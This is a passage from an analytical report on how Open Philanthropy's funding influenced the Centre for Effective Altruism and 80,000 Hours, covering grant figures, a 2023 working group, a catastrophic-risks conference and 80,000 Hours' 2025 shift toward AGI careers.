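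| 2023 | 15.7 | about 25 |
| 2024 | 23.2 | about 20 |
| 2025 | | 21.8 |

The grants for 2019 and 2020 include money for CEA's own grants to local groups. A grant can also cover more than one year, so dividing one column by the other does not give the funder's share. The 2024 figure is the least certain. As of October 2024, Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism General Support* (2024) listed a grant of $9.0 million made that May. The $23.2 million on the list may be the same grant after a later increase, or a companion grant.

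Across all purposes, the list has 22 grants worth about $108 million. About 92% of that money came from the GCR capacity-building program, and none of the grants falls under global health and wellbeing. Some grants paid for things outside CEA's regular programs, such as a coworking space in Harvard Square ($8.9 million).

Critics of CEA's dependence usually cite a figure of 80%. One commenter on the EA Forum wrote that the GCR program had supplied 80% of CEA's budget in 2023, a figure that comes from a footnote in West's post. West explained that the program tried to pay no more than its "fair share" of the funding for organizations like CEA, and that in 2023 this was 80%. He understood that later shares would depend on how much other money was available for building up work on catastrophic risks. The program was apparently trying to share costs with funders who had similar priorities, so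 the other 20% did not necessarily come from people who cared more about health or animals.

CEA has been less exact about its funding since then. In August 2024 its new chief executive wrote that the same program still supplied the majority of it. Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2025), which covers the year to June 2025, says the British charity that housed CEA depended on Open Philanthropy for most of its money. That statement also covers the charity's other projects, several of which left during the year. The evidence best supports a share of 80% in 2023 and more than half since.

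West also said he knew of no case in which Open Philanthropy had told CEA to stop doing something because it had too little to do with catastrophic risks. But he said Open Philanthropy had declined to fund some activities for that reason, and in practice CEA did not do them unless it found money elsewhere. This is the most direct evidence that the funder's priorities changed CEA's work, and the change did not require Open Philanthropy to instruct or persuade anyone at CEA.

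West especially wanted to find other donors for the forum, because part of its value is that it hosts criticism of powerful people and organizations. He knew of no donor who had pressed CEA to remove a post, but he still found it uncomfortable to ask a funder to pay for most of a site that hosts criticism of that funder.

Donors with other priorities had little reason to help fill CEA's funding gap. West expected a gap of $3.6 million in 2024, assuming that Open Philanthropy would pay 80% of a $28.2 million budget and that established donors would give $2 million. A commenter calculated that Open Philanthropy would provide between 80% and 92% of CEA's funding, depending on how much of the gap CEA filled, and thought the difference would hardly affect Open Philanthropy's influence. On this view, a main donor's influence weakens noticeably only as the organization comes close to being able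 to survive, in a smaller form, without that donor.

Another commenter pointed out that $3.6 million would cover the annual budgets of Charity Entrepreneurship and Probably Good, a career adviser, plus half the budget of Giving What We Can, which promotes giving pledges. A donor who wanted more attention for health or animals could therefore do much more by funding those organizations than by slightly reducing CEA's dependence on its main funder. Each donor's choice was sensible, and together those choices left CEA with only one.

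### The working group of March 2023

In March 2023, four months after FTX collapsed, Berger invited colleagues and leaders of organizations that Open Philanthropy funded to discuss the movement's future. They were to consider whether it should do less outreach under the name of effective altruism and more for particular causes. *Update on cause area focus working group* (2023), by the Open Philanthropy employee who staffed the group, gives the membership:

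- From Open Philanthropy came Berger, the employee who wrote the account, and Claire Zabel and James Snowden, who ran the two movement-building programs.
- From its grantees came Max Dalton and Nicole Ross of CEA, Niel Bowerman of 80,000 Hours and William MacAskill of the Global Priorities Institute, a research center at Oxford.

The group met only twice, partly because its members had trouble finding disagreements that would affect anyone's decisions. They circulated memos and gathered a little evidence on how the FTX collapse had changed people's views of effective altruism. At the end, eight people filled in an anonymous survey after being told to answer quickly and not think too hard. On most questions, 0 meant strong disagreement, 5 neutrality and 10 strong agreement.

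| Proposal | Answers |
|---|---|
| Replace at least one EA Global with a conference on existential risk or AI risk | 7 to 9, mean 7.9 |
| Shift outreach from effective altruism toward specific causes (5 = no change) | Mostly 6 to 8, with one 3 |
| Stop running EA Global, at least in its current form | 1 to 3 |
| Run only conferences on specific causes or questions | 3 agreed, 5 disagreed |
| Take "EA" out of the forum's name | 3 agreed, 5 disagreed |
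| Create an Open Philanthropy program for effective altruism as such | 5 agreed, 2 disagreed, 1 neutral |

Nobody scored the conference proposal below 7, so both the funder's staff and the grantees' staff supported it. The survey cannot show whether the grantees' staff would have supported it if their funder had not convened the discussion. Responses were anonymous, but this gave limited protection to eight people who had just discussed the same questions together. Still, the group did not vote as a bloc, since it split over the forum's name and over whether general conferences should continue at all.

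If all eight participants answered the survey, the last row of the table implies that at least one Open Philanthropy employee wanted a program that funded effective altruism for its own sake, since only four participants worked elsewhere. Critics of the existing arrangement favor the same remedy. Six of the eight also thought that a significant share of the movement's outreach problematically understated its concern with existential risk. Some of the pressure for conferences on specific causes therefore came from a wish to be more candid about existing priorities.

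The group had no decision-making power, and the account of its work reported no radical plans at any of the organizations. The account did describe two developments in line with the group's discussion. CEA, "partly prompted by Open Phil", was looking into making one of the next year's conferences explicitly about existential risk. Zabel's team expected to spend proportionally more on building specific longtermist fields and less on effective altruism, though it still planned to invest meaningfully in the latter. According to the account, the team's shift was already under way independently of the group.

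This addition is a fair answer to the claim that the working group redirected Open Philanthropy, but it is weaker evidence that the grantees were free of influence. CEA's representatives now knew that their main funder expected to spend a smaller proportion of its money on general movement building. An organization that wanted another grant could infer that it should do less of that work.

Several readers objected to how Open Philanthropy had organized the discussion. One, who worked mostly on present-day causes, did not think a funder should lead the most important talks about a movement's future, and suggested that CEA or a wider forum lead them instead. Another noticed that many members were current or former trustees and senior staff of Effective Ventures, and that nobody represented animal welfare. A New York organizer wanted to hear from people who ran local groups and saw newcomers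 every week.

A funder is entitled to ask its grantees for advice on spending its own money, but the objection carries more weight here because four of the six proposals in the table concerned what CEA should do with its conferences and forum. The reader who objected to Open Philanthropy's leadership still rather liked the idea of an AI conference, hoping it would leave more room at the other conferences for people with different interests.

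### A conference on catastrophic risks

CEA held the experimental conference in the San Francisco Bay Area on 2–4 February 2024, adding "Global Catastrophic Risks" to the EA Global name. Zachary Robinson, who became chief executive later that month, gave three reasons for the conference in his August 2024 post on CEA's principles: the funder's priorities, the staff's interest in trying events on single causes, and the people who already came to Bay Area conferences. Those conferences had long attracted so many AI safety researchers that people from other fields got less out of them, so the new title was partly a way to tell attendees what to expect.

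The events team had also been exploring a conference on global health and, more tentatively, one on farm animals. Those two ideas had no generous backer and did not go ahead. The conference that did go ahead was on the subject its main funder was most eager to support. Most of the events team also leaned toward catastrophic risks, so this does not prove that the funder's enthusiasm was decisive.

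Critics of the announcement complained that a body named after effective altruism should not give one of its main conferences to only some of the movement's causes. Opinion did not depend only on which cause people worked on, and one animal advocate wanted CEA to go further and replace most general conferences with specialized ones. The advocate had found that people at EA Global mostly talked to others in their own field anyway.

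The conference had 820 attendees, and 184 of them answered a survey afterward. Of those respondents, 37% found it more valuable than an ordinary EA Global, 34% about as valuable and 9% less valuable, while 20% had never been to one. Attendees were slightly more willing to recommend it than the previous year's Bay Area conference (an average of 8.78 out of 10, up from 8.54), but they made fewer new connections (an average of 9.05, down from 11.5).

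The ratings are favorable, but less than a quarter of attendees gave them, and people who wanted to talk about malaria had good reason to stay away. The survey is more informative about whom the theme attracted. About 90% of respondents thought they would probably have come without it. A few first-time attendees with long careers said they came because of the theme, but overall it changed the program more than the audience. Some attendees complained that there was too much about AI compared with other catastrophic risks.

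CEA did not repeat the experiment the next year. It held two ordinary EA Global conferences later in 2024, and the 2025 Bay Area conference had no theme. *Update on EA Global costs and 2024 CEA Events Team* reports 2,870 attendees at the three 2024 conferences, and the themed one accounted for 29% of them. The working group had scored this proposal between 7 and 9, the funder had encouraged it, and most attendees were pleased with the result. The format would probably have lasted more than a year if CEA had simply followed its funder's wishes.

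### Principles first, with constraints

Robinson came to CEA from Open Philanthropy, its main funder. CEA's *Meet the team* lists his previous job as chief of staff there, where he managed grantmaking and communications teams and helped find new causes for the global health and wellbeing portfolio. CEA's board had been open to candidates who wanted to take it in a different direction, but in his August 2024 post Robinson promised to keep it "principles-first", meaning that it would promote a way of thinking about how to help others above any particular cause.

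He named four principles. Scope sensitivity means caring more about saving a thousand lives than saving ten. Scout mindset means trying to find out what is true instead of defending what one already believes. Impartiality means helping those who need it most, whether or not they are nearby or similar to oneself. Recognition of tradeoffs means accepting that time and money are limited and choosing accordingly.

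Robinson argued that people who hold these principles can move to new problems as the world changes and can learn from people in other fields. AI safety advocates, for instance, had asked animal welfare campaigners how to win voluntary commitments from companies. He also argued that a community built only around AI safety would be worse prepared for other problems that advanced technology might bring, such as the treatment of digital minds. In favour of the opposite view, he said that a scandal in one cause can damage the others, and that if one cause matters much more than the rest, specialists may do more good by working on it directly.

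CEA favored existential risk when choosing speakers for its 2023 EA Global conferences, a decision that principles do not determine. A third of the main-stage sessions covered topics relevant to every cause, such as career skills and how to set priorities. Of the rest, 64% were about existential risk (about 43% of all main-stage sessions), 21% about global health and development, and 15% about animal welfare.

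The introductory course had a similar balance. Its first three weeks used examples from global health and animal welfare to explain differences in impact and concern for distant others. The next three covered longtermism, the risks from AI and the idea that this may be the most important century in history. The last weeks covered less common causes and thinking for oneself. Robinson expected AI safety to keep getting the most attention, though he sometimes worried that this could go too far.

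He listed CEA's funders among the influences on these choices. He thought it would probably be wrong, given donor intent, to spend the GCR program's money on a conference purely about animal welfare. He also said that CEA had to show progress on measures its funders cared about if it wanted more money. He would have liked to run more events on animals and health but expected obstacles, including the amounts that different funders would pay, his team's limited time and, in some cases, a lack of interest among staff.

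Most of the money came as general support, which a charity can in principle spend as it likes, but Robinson treated it as meant for the purpose of the program that gave it. He may have been right, since few donors would welcome a grantee spending money meant for pandemic preparedness on hen welfare. As a result, a general grant from a specialized program works partly like a restricted one, because the grantee feels obliged to follow the donor's intent.

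His admission that Open Philanthropy's money constrained CEA deserves more weight than a denial would, but the funder evidently did not mind it. He thanked several people at Open Philanthropy, including Eli Rose of the GCR team, for helping to refine the post.

Robinson named two other influences, which pushed CEA in the same direction as its funding. One was the views of its staff. In an informal staff survey in 2023, the most common choice of priority was reducing existential risk, followed by reducing existential risk from AI. CEA also gave some weight to the views of people who had thought a lot about comparing causes and of leaders of related organizations. Robinson worried that this created an echo chamber. CEA could use surveys of an annual leaders' meeting to justify focusing on existential risk, then invite more people from that field to the next meeting, where the surveys would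 support the same conclusion.

He refused to set priorities by polling the whole community. He argued that many members had thought little about the question, and he saw the community as CEA's team rather than its customers. When a commenter asked whether he would give more weight to members who had thought more carefully, he agreed that their views should count as one piece of evidence among many. He added that organizations can influence who stays involved by making it easier to work on some causes than on others.

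If staff, experts and funders all favored existential risk, CEA might have chosen much the same sessions with neutral funding. Robinson's history makes this more plausible. He had managed health and animal welfare programs at Open Philanthropy and had once thought AI safety was a delusion of privileged people in technology. Long conversations with people who shared his values but ranked causes differently changed his mind. By 2024 he ranked AI well above other existential risks, yet he chose to keep CEA working across causes.

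However, staff opinion is not fully independent of funding. An organization that gets most of its income from a catastrophic-risks program can afford to hire for the projects that program supports, and people who care about those projects are more likely to apply. The best evidence therefore comes from cases where the staff and the funder wanted different things. Robinson, for example, wanted more events on animals and health, but a shortage of willing funders was among the obstacles. CEA also seems to have departed from its main funder's direction when it decided to remain a general organization, because the funder was shifting toward specific causes at the time.

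That decision is weaker evidence of CEA's independence than it appears. Open Philanthropy still wanted to fund general movement building, and everyone in the 2023 working group had opposed ending EA Global. Nobody has shown that the funder ever asked CEA to become an AI organization. The decision mainly shows that an organization can depend on a catastrophic-risks program for most of its income without giving up its other causes.

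### Cardiology and the price of talent

In several ways, CEA resembles the cardiology-funded medical center that one critic imagined. Most of CEA's events staff leaned toward the funder's subject, and CEA gave that subject one of its main conferences. The critic concluded that CEA should make its priorities very clear and not claim to speak for the whole movement, and thought a change of name would be a good start.

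The analogy does not establish how much attention the funder's subject deserves. Heart disease kills more people than any other disease, so a medical center that gave it extra attention would not necessarily be biased. People who think AI is by far the world's most serious problem could say the same about the 64% of cause-specific sessions on existential risk, or even call that share too low.

CEA's events team wrote that support from catastrophic-risk funders let it maintain programs for every cause, including some with no direct connection to those risks. The global catastrophic risks program paid for 80% of CEA's budget in 2023, while existential risk took up about 43% of main-stage conference sessions. The sessions are only a rough measure of what the money bought, and the program had its own reasons to value general sessions. But if the program had withdrawn, people interested in health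 and animals would also have lost most of their conference.

The argument about the name depends on whom CEA represents. A member of the team that founded EA Global argued that CEA has authority because the community gave it the job of running shared institutions, and that the work its members contribute is worth far more than its donors' money. On this view, CEA owes the community a say in how it runs those institutions. Another commenter replied that anyone may organize a conference, and that EA Global became central at least partly because it was better than the alternatives. Members who dislike its choice of speakers, in this commenter's view, can start their own conference.

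The reply is more convincing for conferences than for university groups. A university may have enough interested students to sustain one effective altruism group but not two, so whoever funds the existing group has considerable influence over what students hear. Starting a rival conference is also hard, because it would need a large donor and another weekend when hundreds of people are willing to travel.

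One commenter on West's post would have much preferred CEA to get half its money from the GCR program and 35% from Open Philanthropy's health and wellbeing side. West answered that CEA had asked the health and wellbeing side for funding. That side had paid for a summit on effective giving, which CEA's events team organized. As he understood it, CEA had more success with the GCR program because that program would pay more for talent.

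This fits the two programs' different views of whether people or money were scarcer, and it explains the imbalance without assuming that anyone set out to change others' priorities. The commenter accepted the explanation but disliked its implication that the priorities of the movement's main community organization depended heavily on what two teams at one funder would pay for recruits.

CEA also could not have achieved the preferred split in 2023 without becoming much smaller or finding new donors. That year, 35% of its budget would have been about $11 million, and the health and wellbeing program for movement building had roughly $10 million a year for all its grantees. The program has grown since, and Coefficient Giving made careers and talent organizations the subject of one of its calls for 2026. The gap in what the two sides will pay for talent may therefore be narrowing, though a call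 for career advisers does not necessarily help a general conference.

The giving summit also suggests that funding shaped which specialized events CEA ran, both on existential security and on other subjects. The same team had organized two summits on existential security, and it ran the giving summit when the other side of Open Philanthropy was willing to pay for an event that suited its own priorities.

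### Strategy and funding in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025, Robinson and his chief of staff published a strategy for the next two years. CEA would remain a single organization and keep its principles-first approach, "rather than becoming an AI org". It would also take more responsibility for the movement as a whole by recruiting more people, improving the movement's reputation and finding it more donors. They were grateful to Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy but warned that depending on a single point of failure put the whole community at risk.

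The previous year, CEA had cut its spending by $5.9 million, or 24%, largely by making its conferences less expensive, while hiring more than 20 people. A given amount of outside money covers a larger share of the smaller budget, but CEA did not cut nearly enough to operate without its main funder.

CEA has since expanded both its general work and its work on AI. Effective Ventures reported that in the year to June 2025 CEA supported more than 100 university groups and held the largest EA Global so far, with 1,596 attendees in London. That year CEA also set up special events teams for experienced members, one for AI and one for work on the movement itself. The report mentions no equivalent team for health or animals.

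CEA's general work grew quickly. In *Building sustainable momentum* (2026), Robinson and his chief of staff reported that the number of people engaging with CEA's programs rose by 20–25% in 2025 at each level of involvement, against a target of 7.5–10%. CEA spent $21.8 million that year, and its core staff grew from 42 to 66, partly because it took on staff from Effective Ventures and merged with EA Funds in July. The animal welfare fund it acquired in the merger raised $9.9 million in 2025, almost as much as in the previous three years combined. CEA made that fund a model for its others, which it would be unlikely to do if it were quietly turning into an AI group.

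CEA's growth targets count people at each level of involvement, whichever cause they choose, while the GCR program's survey covers only people in or near work on catastrophic risks. So far CEA has been able to grow without choosing between the two measures, because a larger conference can attract more people who count toward each.

In *Moving on from the EA Forum* (2026), the forum's departing head wrote that the site had needed a steadier supply of good writing from a small group of strong contributors. That plan did not fit CEA's goals, and the team worked mainly on growth and spent much less time on the forum. Nothing in this account suggests pressure from a funder, but the place where members most often criticize the movement's funders became a lower priority for the organization that runs it.

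CEA has made less progress on its financial dependence than on its size. Its 2025 strategy included diversifying its own funding, but its most concrete steps have been to raise money for others. It merged with EA Funds, appointed a director to expand the funds' work, and plans to hire a director of partnerships. Robinson and his chief of staff wrote in their progress report that a key part of both jobs would be raising money for the wider movement rather than for CEA's operating costs.

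CEA is also separating from Effective Ventures, which decided in 2023 that all its projects should become independent. In early 2026 CEA was the last project left and hoped to leave by the middle of the year. Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism Spinout Costs* (2024) records $460,000 toward the British side of the separation, and the funder made another grant for the American side. This money came from the same GCR program as most of CEA's budget.

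## 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours gives free advice to people who want to do good with their careers. Its name refers to the approximate number of hours in a working life. It runs a website, a podcast, a job board, one-on-one advising and a headhunting service that suggests candidates to employers. It is also one of the main ways people find effective altruism. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) reported that 59% of respondents to the 2024 EA Survey said the organization was important for getting them involved, a larger share than for any other factor.

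On 20 March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would put its "proactive effort" into helping people work on a safe transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. The same month, CEA ruled out becoming an AI organization. Both organizations got most of their money from the same program at Open Philanthropy, so dependence on that program cannot fully explain why 80,000 Hours narrowed its work.

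### What changed and what stayed

According to 80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), staff would now ask how much any new work helped make AI go better. Work on engineered pandemics could qualify, because AI may make them easier to cause, but most work on malaria or factory farming could not. Niel Bowerman, the chief executive, posted tentative plans for each program on 4 April in the forum discussion *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025).

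| Program | Before | Plan in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| New articles | Several causes | Only topics relevant to AI safety |
| Podcast | About 40% of episodes on AI over two years | About 80% on AI |
| Advising | Priority for people interested in the top problems, especially AI | Much the same, with a higher bar for people not mainly interested in AI |
| Job board | Jobs in many causes | Probably fewer jobs in health, climate and animal welfare, chosen with more automation |
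| Headhunting | AI | AI |

80,000 Hours kept its old articles and podcast episodes online but warned that it might feature those on subjects other than AI less prominently. New visitors to the website would still start with the career guide, which teaches readers to compare problems for themselves.

The cuts were deepest in work where causes competed for staff time. A job board can list posts at both malaria charities and AI labs, but a month a writer spends on malaria is unavailable for AI. Luisa Rodriguez, one of the podcast's hosts, wrote that only about 12 of its 38 main episodes in 2024 had focused on AI. If the podcast kept releasing the same number of episodes, the new plan would cut those on other topics from 26 a year to about eight.

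### The reasons it gave

80,000 Hours (2025) opened its original announcement on the EA Forum by saying that staff thought AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030, much sooner than most of them would have predicted five years earlier. They saw large risks and fairly little work to reduce them, and they wanted to help people influence AI before governments and companies settled its laws and norms.

In its later strategy, 80,000 Hours (2026) warned that advanced AI could help a small group seize power or design extremely destructive weapons, and that AI systems with goals of their own could try to disempower humanity. It estimated that a few thousand people were working on these problems, compared with millions on conventional social issues.

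Bowerman said staff mainly used a Google DeepMind definition of AGI, which requires a system to perform at least as well as half of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The announcement had also cited a public forecast from the prediction site Metaculus. One commenter objected that a system could meet the forecast's criteria by passing a few benchmarks, assembling a model car and imitating a person in conversation, and still be unable to replace a knowledge worker. Bowerman agreed that the forecast was a mediocre proxy and said he had included it mainly to show how far expectations had moved.

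Cody Fenwick, who also worked at 80,000 Hours, noted that the same forecast had moved from 2056–2058 in March 2022 to 2030. More than 1,500 people had contributed to it, and presumably few of them depended on grants. An organization that based its timelines on public evidence would have felt much more urgency in 2025 than in 2022, whoever paid its staff.

By early 2026 the organization had changed its timeline for AGI from "by 2030" to "within the next decade." It explained in a note that it now thought AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030. It kept its strategy, which is consistent with its reasoning, because a student would probably choose much the same career whether AGI came in 2029 or in 2033.

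80,000 Hours did not mention its funders in the announcement, and neither did the seven staff members, including Bowerman, who answered questions in the discussion. One commenter was content with the change if it was what the "staff, leadership, and donors want", but nobody from 80,000 Hours responded to the remark about donors. CEA's chief executive, by contrast, had openly listed funders among the influences on his choices.

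80,000 Hours said that it lacked the writers and researchers to cover AI well and wanted to do so before covering other topics. More money could have paid for a separate team on health or animals. Staff did not say whether they had asked any donor to fund one.

### Who ranked AI first, and who narrowed first

80,000 Hours has ranked risks from AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, a year before its first grant from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy (2017) described the $1.125 million grant as one of a small number of grants to organizations that supported the effective altruism community. 80,000 Hours planned to hire several people, raise salaries and expand its marketing.

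At first, Open Philanthropy limited how much 80,000 Hours could depend on it. In 2017 it expected its next grant to be the smallest of three amounts, one of which was whatever 80,000 Hours raised from other donors that year. The grant came to $510,000, and a year later Open Philanthropy gave more than nine times as much.

Open Philanthropy lists 13 grants to 80,000 Hours, worth $39.4 million in all. The table sets them against the costs and staff numbers that 80,000 Hours published in its review:

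| Year | Grants ($m) | Of which for marketing ($m) | Costs of 80,000 Hours ($m) | Staff and contractors (full-time equivalent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.1 | | | |
| 2018 | 0.5 | | | |
| 2019 | 4.8 | | | |
| 2020 | 3.5 | | 3.2 | 15 |
| 2021 | 0 | | 3.4 | 16 |
| 2022 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 6.7 | 24 |
| 2023 | 15.9 | 4.9 | 9.1 | 34 |
| 2024 | 6.6 | | 10.4 | 37 |
| 2025 (February) | 2.7 | 2.7 | | |

The grants made from 2022 to 2024 total $26.8 million, slightly more than the $26.1 million that 80,000 Hours spent in those years, but some of the money was for later use. Without the October 2024 grant, which probably paid for 2025, the total is $20.2 million, or 77% of spending. Three-quarters is therefore a reasonable low estimate of the funder's share, far above GiveWell's limit of 20%.

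80,000 Hours' *Our donors* lists more than £20 million in total from Coefficient Giving, at least ten times as much as from the next largest donor. Coefficient Giving gave again in 2026, after 80,000 Hours' shift to AI.

The largest grants came after a period of fast growth. Between 2020 and 2022, podcast listening doubled, and advising calls and job board clicks tripled, according to 80,000 Hours (2023). A funder looking for successful organizations that already put AI first would have noticed 80,000 Hours. But growth also made losing the funder more damaging. The organization could have survived on about $3.4 million a year in 2021, but by 2024 it needed three times that to keep its staff.

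The dates in order are:

| Date | 80,000 Hours | Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | | Starts funding AI safety |
| 2016 | Ranks AI as the top problem | |
| 2017 | | Makes its first grant to 80,000 Hours |
| June 2022 | | Makes its first marketing grant to 80,000 Hours |
| March 2023 | Bowerman joins the working group on the movement's future | Convenes the group and expects to spend proportionally more on specific fields |
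| January 2024 | Appoints Bowerman chief executive | |
| August 2024 | | Opens a separate call for AI capacity-building |
| October 2024 | | Gives $6.6 million in general support |
| February 2025 | | Gives $2.7 million for marketing |
| March 2025 | Announces its focus on AGI | |

Grants cannot explain why 80,000 Hours ranked AI first, because the ranking came before them. The organization might have hoped for a grant in 2016, but Open Philanthropy was only beginning to support movement building then.

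For nine years, 80,000 Hours ranked AI first but still published on health, animals and nuclear weapons. It decided to stop covering other causes in depth two years after its funder's team had said more funding would go to AI, and seven months after the funder had opened its AI call. The ranking came before the funder's shift and the funder had no part in it, but the funder may have influenced the decision to cut back on other causes.

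By the 2020 grant, the stated purpose had also changed from supporting effective altruism to building Open Philanthropy's "community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction". Open Philanthropy may have edited the 2020 wording later, since it now files even the 2017 grant under the program's current name. If the wording is original, 80,000 Hours had known for five years that its main funder valued it for work on catastrophic risks.

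### The marketing grant of February 2025

The last grant before the announcement was for "marketing and advertising", according to the copy of the funder's record in Longterm Wiki's *Grant* (2026). The $2.7 million grant equaled about a quarter of 80,000 Hours' 2024 spending. Together with the previous October's general support, it brought the total for the five months before the announcement to $9.3 million, or 90% of a year's costs.

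One would expect this sequence if the funder had influenced the decision. 80,000 Hours knew that the program was moving toward AI, and would need to renew its grants for years. Its leaders had a reason to make the plan attractive to the program while an application was open.

The same sequence would occur if the program chose to fund 80,000 Hours because the organization already prioritized AI. The program wanted more people to work on AI safety, and 80,000 Hours had ranked AI first since 2016 and favored it in advising and headhunting. Advertising the organization therefore made sense whether or not it dropped its other causes. The program had also paid for its marketing three times before, so the February grant looks more like a renewal of that support than a reward for narrowing its focus to AI.

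The one-month gap is almost no help in deciding which account is right. Given how long Open Philanthropy's investigations usually take, this one probably began between November 2024 and January 2025. Chana Messinger, who had recently joined 80,000 Hours, wrote that the organization had been talking about the shift for more than a year. The two processes must have overlapped, and the grantmakers may well have known about the plan. Distinguishing the accounts would require knowing what the program would have paid if 80,000 Hours had stayed broad. The program had supported a broad 80,000 Hours for eight years, which is evidence against a threat, but its own priorities had narrowed in the meantime.

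In the second quarter of 2025, 80,000 Hours found that its advertisements and YouTube sponsorships were not attracting promising users as cheaply as it wanted. It cut marketing spending from about $3 million a year to about $1 million, only months after receiving the grant. If it had mainly wanted to please its funder, it would have had little reason to publish that finding.

### Objections and replies

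Many critics agreed that AI mattered most but still thought 80,000 Hours had made a mistake. One was excited about the new direction but wanted it to have a separate name, because smaller groups could not quickly replace a broad career adviser with thirteen years of experience and a trusted brand. Another, who worked on AI full-time, cited survey evidence that about 30% of effective altruists would not have joined a movement that did not focus on their top cause. A French donor had found effective altruism through the site's general advice and later gave the largest share of his yearly donations to AI. He was quite sure he would have skipped a site about AI careers.

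Arden Koehler, who led the website team, accepted that the audience might shrink. She hoped to reach new people, such as older readers who respond to urgency, and thought that careers differ so much in impact that a smaller audience could still do more good. If 80,000 Hours lost 30% of its readers at random, the share of the remaining readers who go into AI would have to rise by 43% to keep the number of AI careers the same. The actual increase needed is smaller because the readers most likely to leave are those least likely to work on AI, but 80,000 Hours would also lose people like the French donor.

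Koehler and her colleagues had considered creating a second website. She leaned against it, largely because readers of the existing site would still have learned too little about how soon AGI might come and how many kinds of risk it might bring. Fenwick added that 80,000 Hours could not easily spin off its other work because no part of the organization had a separate focus.

An organizer at the University of Chicago said his group had always asked participants in its introductory course to sign up for advice from 80,000 Hours, but would probably stop. He had already felt uncomfortable presenting the service as suitable for every cause. The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda thought the change was an improvement because an adviser with strong views should be open about them. Another commenter replied that an adviser who is open about their views must still decide how directive to be. A therapist,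 for example, can hold firm opinions and still let the client decide, although 80,000 Hours had never worked quite like that.

The lack of consultation bothered people on both sides of the argument about AI. An AI safety researcher did not want a public vote, but he found it odd that one organization's staff had made a choice likely to change the character of the whole movement. A commenter who broadly accepted the decision wanted more warning, though he thought 80,000 Hours owed the community less than the EA Forum or a university group does, because anyone can start another career advice organization. Bowerman answered that 80,000 Hours existed to help solve the world's most pressing problems, not to bring people into effective altruism.

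Bowerman also apologized for the tone. A commenter who thought the announcement ignored the people it would hurt had suggested some kinder sentences, and he wished he had included more of that mood. Koehler said she had reviewed the text for clarity and should have done more to show awareness of the downsides. Messinger wrote that the shift "could definitely be a mistake" if it lost part of the audience, was based on an overestimate of the risk from AI, or damaged the community that new recruits come from.

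CEA did not take over the abandoned work. Its chief of staff, Oscar Howie, supported 80,000 Hours' right to act on new information and expected CEA to fill some of the gaps. But Robinson thought CEA was the wrong organization to provide general career advice for now, because it had few staff for the job. He hoped Probably Good would provide more of it. Coefficient Giving, whose catastrophic-risks team funds 80,000 Hours, has since expanded its health side's grants to career organizations, so it may also end up funding 80,000 Hours' replacements.

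### A change of view or of presentation?

Two years before the announcement, five of the eight people who answered the working group's survey thought 80,000 Hours should be more explicit about its focus on existential risk. Bowerman, then on its staff, was in the group. He became chief executive ten months later and led the organization to do roughly what the five had wanted. He may have been one of the five, been persuaded by the discussion, or reached the view later for other reasons.

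In 2025, staff described much of the shift as greater openness about views they already held. Koehler called it something of a continuation, since 80,000 Hours had long given existential risks more priority than the rest of the movement did. Fenwick wrote that the website did not fully reflect the urgency staff felt. The advising and headhunting teams, which deal with individual careers, had to change very little.

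Candor alone would not have required such large cuts, however. 80,000 Hours could have put AI at the top of its home page and kept commissioning articles on global health. One critic pointed out that it had also recently given factory farming and war between great powers more prominence on its list of problems, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it had already planned the shift and was only slow to admit it. Staff had come to believe that AGI might be only a few years away, which made time spent on anything else seem harder to justify. The announcement revealed both the organization's long-standing ranking of problems and this new sense of urgency.

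The distinction affects how much influence the funder could have had. The rapid progress of AI is an obvious source of the sense of urgency, and it is separate from the funder. But the wish to be more explicit was already common in a group that the funder had convened, and half of that group's members worked for the funder. If Open Philanthropy influenced the decision, it more likely affected how openly and completely 80,000 Hours acted on its ranking than the ranking itself.

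### Results and changes in 2025 and 2026

Video became the most visible part of the new strategy. In July 2025, 80,000 Hours launched a YouTube channel, *AI in Context*, with a 34-minute film about AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. The film had 5.1 million views by the September review. Mainly because of video, people had already spent more than twice as many hours with 80,000 Hours' material in 2025 as in all of 2024. But view counts are a poor measure of effects on careers, and 80,000 Hours had not yet decided how to measure the program's success.

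The job board and headhunting service have results closer to the organization's purpose. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026) reports about 181 newly discovered placements through the job board, based on a survey of 91 organizations, but also more weak applicants than in 2024. The headhunting team ran 187 searches for 79 organizations in one quarter of 2026, compared with 129 in all of 2024. According to De Santis (2026), the team had helped place more than 40 people since 2025. Roughly half of the people employers hired after a search had never been in the team's database, so many of these employers were finding staff without it.

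These figures cannot settle the argument with the critics, because they count placements at AI safety groups as successes but omit students who would have gone into global health and never found the site.

80,000 Hours reached 50 staff in early 2026. It prepared a new edition of its career guide for publication by Penguin Random House that May. The new edition keeps the general advice and adds two chapters on AI. In its May 2026 strategy, 80,000 Hours describes its focus a little differently than in the announcement, as "existential-scale issues" arising from advanced AI, including extreme concentration of power and AI-enabled biological risks. It still considers itself part of effective altruism, but it wants to act on its own views and reach a much wider audience.

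It also still calls itself cause-neutral and says it would change its work if it no longer thought AI was the most pressing problem. That may become harder in practice, because the same strategy lists an "AI-focused internal culture" among the organization's top values, and people who join to work on AI are unlikely to be the first to conclude that something else matters more. Koehler acknowledged a version of this difficulty in a later forum comment, writing that it is hard to pursue a chosen approach with enough focus while staying open to changing one's mind.

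## Research institutes: the Global Priorities Institute, Forethought and Rethink Priorities

CEA and 80,000 Hours rely partly on full-time researchers to compare causes. If those researchers depend on the same funder as the two organizations, their agreement with that funder is weaker evidence than it seems. The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, the Forethought Foundation and Rethink Priorities did much of this research. In 2025 the Global Priorities Institute closed, and a new organization called Forethought opened to study the transition to advanced AI. Rethink Priorities still works on several causes, but its AI policy team has become a separate organization.

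### The Global Priorities Institute

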